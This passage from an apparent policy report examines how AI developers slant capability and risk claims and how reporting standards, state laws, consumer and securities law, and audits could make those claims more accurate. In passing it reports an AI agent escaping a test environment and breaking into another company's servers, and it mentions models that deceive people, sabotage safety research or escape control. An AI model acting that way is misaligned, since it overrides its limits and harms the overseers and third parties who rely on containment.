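A company's first false alarm causes most of the loss of trust. An accurate warning does not restore that trust, because careful and alarmist companies are equally likely to warn about a dangerous model. The company can rebuild trust only slowly, by releasing harmless models without raising an alarm. After one false alarm, one such release lowers the chance that the company is alarmist from 86% to 73%.

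Real audiences may behave differently. They might blame every AI company for one company's false alarm, or forget it within a month. They may also mistake a sound warning for a false alarm when precautions prevent the harm. An experiment could randomly assign people to read accurate or exaggerated accounts of the same model, tell them later what the model could do, and then measure how they respond to a new, well-supported warning. It would need to follow them for months, since a drop in trust right after the correction might not last.

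### Wasted alarm or late preparation

Whether a doubtful warning is worth acting on depends on what the action costs. Let P be the chance that the danger is real, B the loss that acting would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting. Acting pays when

P > C / B

If a bank can check its defences for $2 million and might prevent a loss of $100 million, it should act on any warning with more than a 2% chance of being right. A warning from a company that has already raised two false alarms is still well above that threshold. A government considering an order that would cost $1 billion and prevent a loss of $3 billion needs a warning with more than a 33% chance of being right. In the example above, a first warning would justify the order, but a warning after one false alarm would not.

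Slanted claims do the most harm when the response to them is disruptive. Bessent and Powell asked for checks that large banks would find useful anyway, so they risked little by acting before independent tests were available. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June was much more disruptive, so a mistake about those models' abilities would have mattered more. Salaudeen and colleagues mention the dangers of both a false sense of security about unsafe systems and needless restrictions on safe ones.

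Late preparation does the most harm when preparing takes a long time. If an organization needs two years to replace its encryption and gets six months' warning, it is exposed for 18 months. After a false alarm, it would have paid for the new system earlier than necessary but would still have it. The growing understatement in the forecasting example put a milestone nearly eight months too late, which would add about that much time to the exposure of anyone who relied on it.

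Encryption may turn out to be a real case. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in early December that US security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Mowshowitz was waiting for more clarity but advised readers to upgrade in the meantime.

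## Which rules and checks make capability claims more accurate?

Reporting standards mostly make slanted claims easier to notice, while laws mostly make them riskier for developers. Independent tests can do both, provided developers expect somebody to run them.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Researchers from METR, SecureBio and other organizations wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts, including some from frontier AI companies. Part of the checklist covers plain facts, such as the number of questions, the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on during the test. Safeguards matter because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it could answer correctly, and users may later find a way around the refusal.

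Other items concern how the developer reached its conclusion. It should say what result would have changed that conclusion and whether it decided this before the test. It should also say how long its staff had to study the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed about them. These items bear most directly on incentives, because a developer that commits to a passing score in advance can't move it later, and a tight deadline or an internal dispute may be a sign of commercial pressure.

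*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting the circumstances of a test. An audit card lists who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each point. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment.

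All seven reports from the outside testers Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero on disclosing selection and payment. The only three reports with any information on this came from developers. Readers therefore couldn't rule out conflicts of interest among the outside testers, though the missing information doesn't mean there were any.

For academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Medicine has reporting standards for clinical trials, prediction models and studies of diagnostic accuracy that involve AI. None fits the most common kind of AI study, in which researchers give an existing model a set of tasks and report how it did.

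### One vague sentence, rewritten

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a paper whose abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". Its authors tested only GPT-4o mini, with reasoning off and without tools or web search, and the abstract mentions none of this. With invented numbers, a better version might read:

> In March 2026, GPT-4o mini ranked the correct diagnosis first in 41 of 100 written cases, with one attempt per case and no reasoning, tools or web search. Doctors ranked it first in 63 of the same cases. The study did not test a stronger model.

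The result is just as disappointing, but a reader can no longer mistake it for a conclusion about AI in general. The new version is also about nine times as long, which helps explain why authors prefer the old one.

The settings matter because small losses multiply. If each of nine settings preserves 95% of a model's performance, and the effects are independent, the model keeps only 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or 63%, of its full performance. At 90% each, it keeps 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that the effects are not really independent, since extra reasoning can partly make up for missing tools.

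A system card's claim that "the model does not reach the threshold" needs a different fix. A developer that followed STREAM could state the rule it set before testing, for example that a model reaches the threshold if it beats the experts' average on two of three tests, and report that this model did so on one. Outsiders could then check whether the developer's models repeatedly fell just short of the threshold.

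### Who uses the standards?

All of these standards are voluntary. VERSIO-AI is still a candidate version, which Gringras and Salahshoor have opened to comment for 60 days. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make disclosure a condition of grants. This would change authors' incentives, because a broad claim attracts no attention if the journal won't print it. They also want funders to provide access to better models, which would help authors who test a weak model because they can't afford a strong one.

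State laws might lead more developers to adopt STREAM. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety policies. But California only encourages developers to match such practices in what they disclose about each model.

Disclosure in general has been getting worse. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers reveal about their models. Its average fell from 58 to 40 over the last two releases, though stricter criteria may explain some of the fall. Scoring the system cards of 2026 the way analysts scored those of spring 2025 would measure STREAM's influence directly. In the 2025 analysis, the best-documented tests met only about half of the criteria used.

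### Do private questions help?

As with FrontierMath's withheld problems, testers can compare a model's scores on published and private questions to look for signs that it trained on the published ones. The size of the private set determines how small a gap they can detect. With n questions of each kind and a true success rate of p, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

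If a model gets half the questions right, the standard error of the difference between its scores on two kinds of question is 10 percentage points with 50 questions of each kind and 2.2 points with 1,000. A reliable finding needs a gap about twice the standard error, so with 50 questions of each kind the gap would have to be at least about 20 points.

Private questions also lose their secrecy with use. To test a closed model, an outsider normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so secrecy then depends on the developer's promise not to keep them or train on them. Keeping questions secret also doesn't prevent exaggerated wording, or stop a developer from making too little effort on a test it would like its model to fail.

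### What do the testers stand to gain?

Government institutes can check companies' claims without having a model of their own to sell. In the case of Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute supported Anthropic's claims about attacks but cast doubt on its claimed lead over rivals. However, where companies can choose whether to give an institute access to their models, the institute has to stay on good terms with them. It may also have reason to make its own country's industry look strong and a foreign rival look weak or dangerous.

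Private evaluators face more direct pressure when the developer pays them. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, publishing it lowers the evaluator's expected revenue by $4 million. An evaluator that takes no money may still be tempted to soften its criticism, because it could lose access to the next model.

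Many developers also want to read a report before publication. They may have good reasons, such as removing details that would help an attacker, but readers cannot tell whether a removed detail was dangerous or just embarrassing. One workable compromise is to let the reviewer say which of its conclusions depend on removed evidence, as METR could in its review of Anthropic.

Future jobs may also influence reports, because the field is small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI. Another writer now works at the state office that receives reports under the law. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the text, but listing them lets readers judge.

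Some of the best evidence that an auditor's incentives matter comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, whose readings tended to fall just under the legal limit although true pollution was often higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as complying when it wasn't, and the factories then polluted less.

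The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a model's ability to help build a weapon. Even so, paying evaluators from a common fund and randomly rechecking their results would suit AI testing, and neither requires unusual courage from evaluators.

### What the new state laws forbid

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer manages that risk (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety policies. New York's RAISE Act has the same clause in the amended version that began as a bill in the New York State Assembly (2026), as does Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

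The New York and Illinois laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. All three laws have the same good-faith exception.

The penalties are small. National Law Review puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer may be able to break the ban on false statements without risking a fine. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. If an honest report would delay a launch by a week,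 a developer might lose more money from the delay than from a fine, even if it were certain to be fined.

Only a state attorney general can sue for these fines. The rules for frontier developers don't cover academic researchers who only test models, and New York also exempts accredited universities in the state that do research on AI models.

### The first alleged breach

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, so only California's has had a chance to influence what companies report. Its first public test came in February 2026, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reports that OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's own safety policy, this rating required extra protection against a model that deceives people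 or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without that protection.

OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which this model could not do. It admitted that its policy was ambiguously worded. OpenAI based its claim that the model lacked this ability on proxy tests and its experts' judgment, and said it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of independent work.

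Even if OpenAI was wrong, the good-faith exception would make a false-statement case hard to win, because nobody had a better test. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The weakness in this design is that a vague plan is harder to break than a precise one, so other companies may have learned from the dispute to write vaguer plans.

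California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued in November, alleging in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public". Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance, considers its safety promises deceptive, and wants it to give up any profits from the practices. Losing those profits could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

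### Older laws against false advertising

Consumer law is better suited to claims that exaggerate what a product can do. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing found 53% on general writing. The case was strong because Workado had published a specific number and somebody had checked it. A slogan such as "our smartest model yet" is much harder to challenge. An accurate score from an unusually generous test, or the best of many private attempts on a leaderboard, would be easier to challenge than the slogan but harder than Workado's figure.

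The same kind of law can also apply when a company understates its product's dangers and markets it as safe. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The FTC's 2026 inquiries also seem to be mainly about safety. CBS News (2026) reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. That leaves mostly competitors, journalists and bloggers to challenge exaggerated benchmark claims.

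Securities law protects investors from important false statements. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. The Supreme Court ruled the same year that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. Under that rule, a company is safer saying nothing about a dangerous AI capability than mentioning it in reassuring terms. Other rules may still require disclosure, as those for share offerings often do.

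As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give regulators this documentation on request. They must also tell businesses that build on the model about its abilities and limits. For the most powerful models, the documentation must describe the evaluation methods and results in detail. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving regulators misleading information. But most of this documentation is never made public, so it does little to help readers judge the claims in a launch post.

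| Law | Covers overstated abilities? | Covers understated dangers? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only statements about catastrophic risk | Yes, if catastrophic | Alleged breach in February 2026, no known fine |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, with audits from 2028 | Starts in January 2027 |
| US consumer law | Yes, in marketing | Yes, if the marketing misleads | Workado case, Florida suit |
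| US securities law | Yes, in statements to investors | Half-truths, and some omissions | Small settlements in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in required documents | Yes, in required documents | Fines possible since August 2026 |

### Will auditors make a difference?

SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but they may lawfully report that they used none. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required audits starting in 2030, to allow time for the number of AI auditors to grow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that, of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits.

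The Illinois law addresses some of the problems with auditors' incentives. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, although the developer can make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. Their report must describe their methods, list the people involved and disclose conflicts of interest, which covers much of the information in an audit card. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

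But developers still choose their auditors and can replace them the following year, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The auditors also check compliance with the law, which does not require them to rerun the tests. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its policy on testing for biological risk without noticing that a poor prompt had made the score too low.

Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards for the audits are settled. The effect on the accuracy of capability claims will depend on whether the auditors retest models and whether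 their findings are made public.

### Secrets, silence and box-ticking

Companies object that disclosure gives away valuable or dangerous information. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called a separate California law, which requires companies to describe their training data, a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The objection is reasonable for training data and weapons tests, but much weaker for the number of attempts, the margin of error or the name of the company that paid the evaluator.

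For hazardous details, STREAM accepts a statement from an independent body that has seen them. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. A court or auditor could later find out whether a company had used secrecy to hide a bad result.

Liability may also lead cautious lawyers to keep a company quiet about catastrophic risk, in interviews as well as reports. The good-faith exception should reassure people who honestly report uncertain findings. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so they cannot stay completely silent. However, the law does not say how detailed a summary must be, and two bland sentences might be enough. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that the claims are easier to verify,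 but this won't help if the summaries contain no numbers.

Checklists have a similar weakness, because a developer can complete one without being candid. Under the scoring rules Staufer and colleagues used, a report that admitted and justified having no independent review would earn full marks for that item. VERSIO-AI also depends on what authors choose to disclose.

A completed checklist at least replaces a vague impression with statements that somebody can check. If a developer writes that it allowed ten attempts per question with all safeguards off, an inspector can compare that with the test records. If inspectors checked a random tenth of such statements, a company with one false entry would have a 10% chance of being caught, and a company with ten would have about a 65% chance. Frequent slanting would therefore be risky even if inspectors had time to check only a small share of the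 statements.
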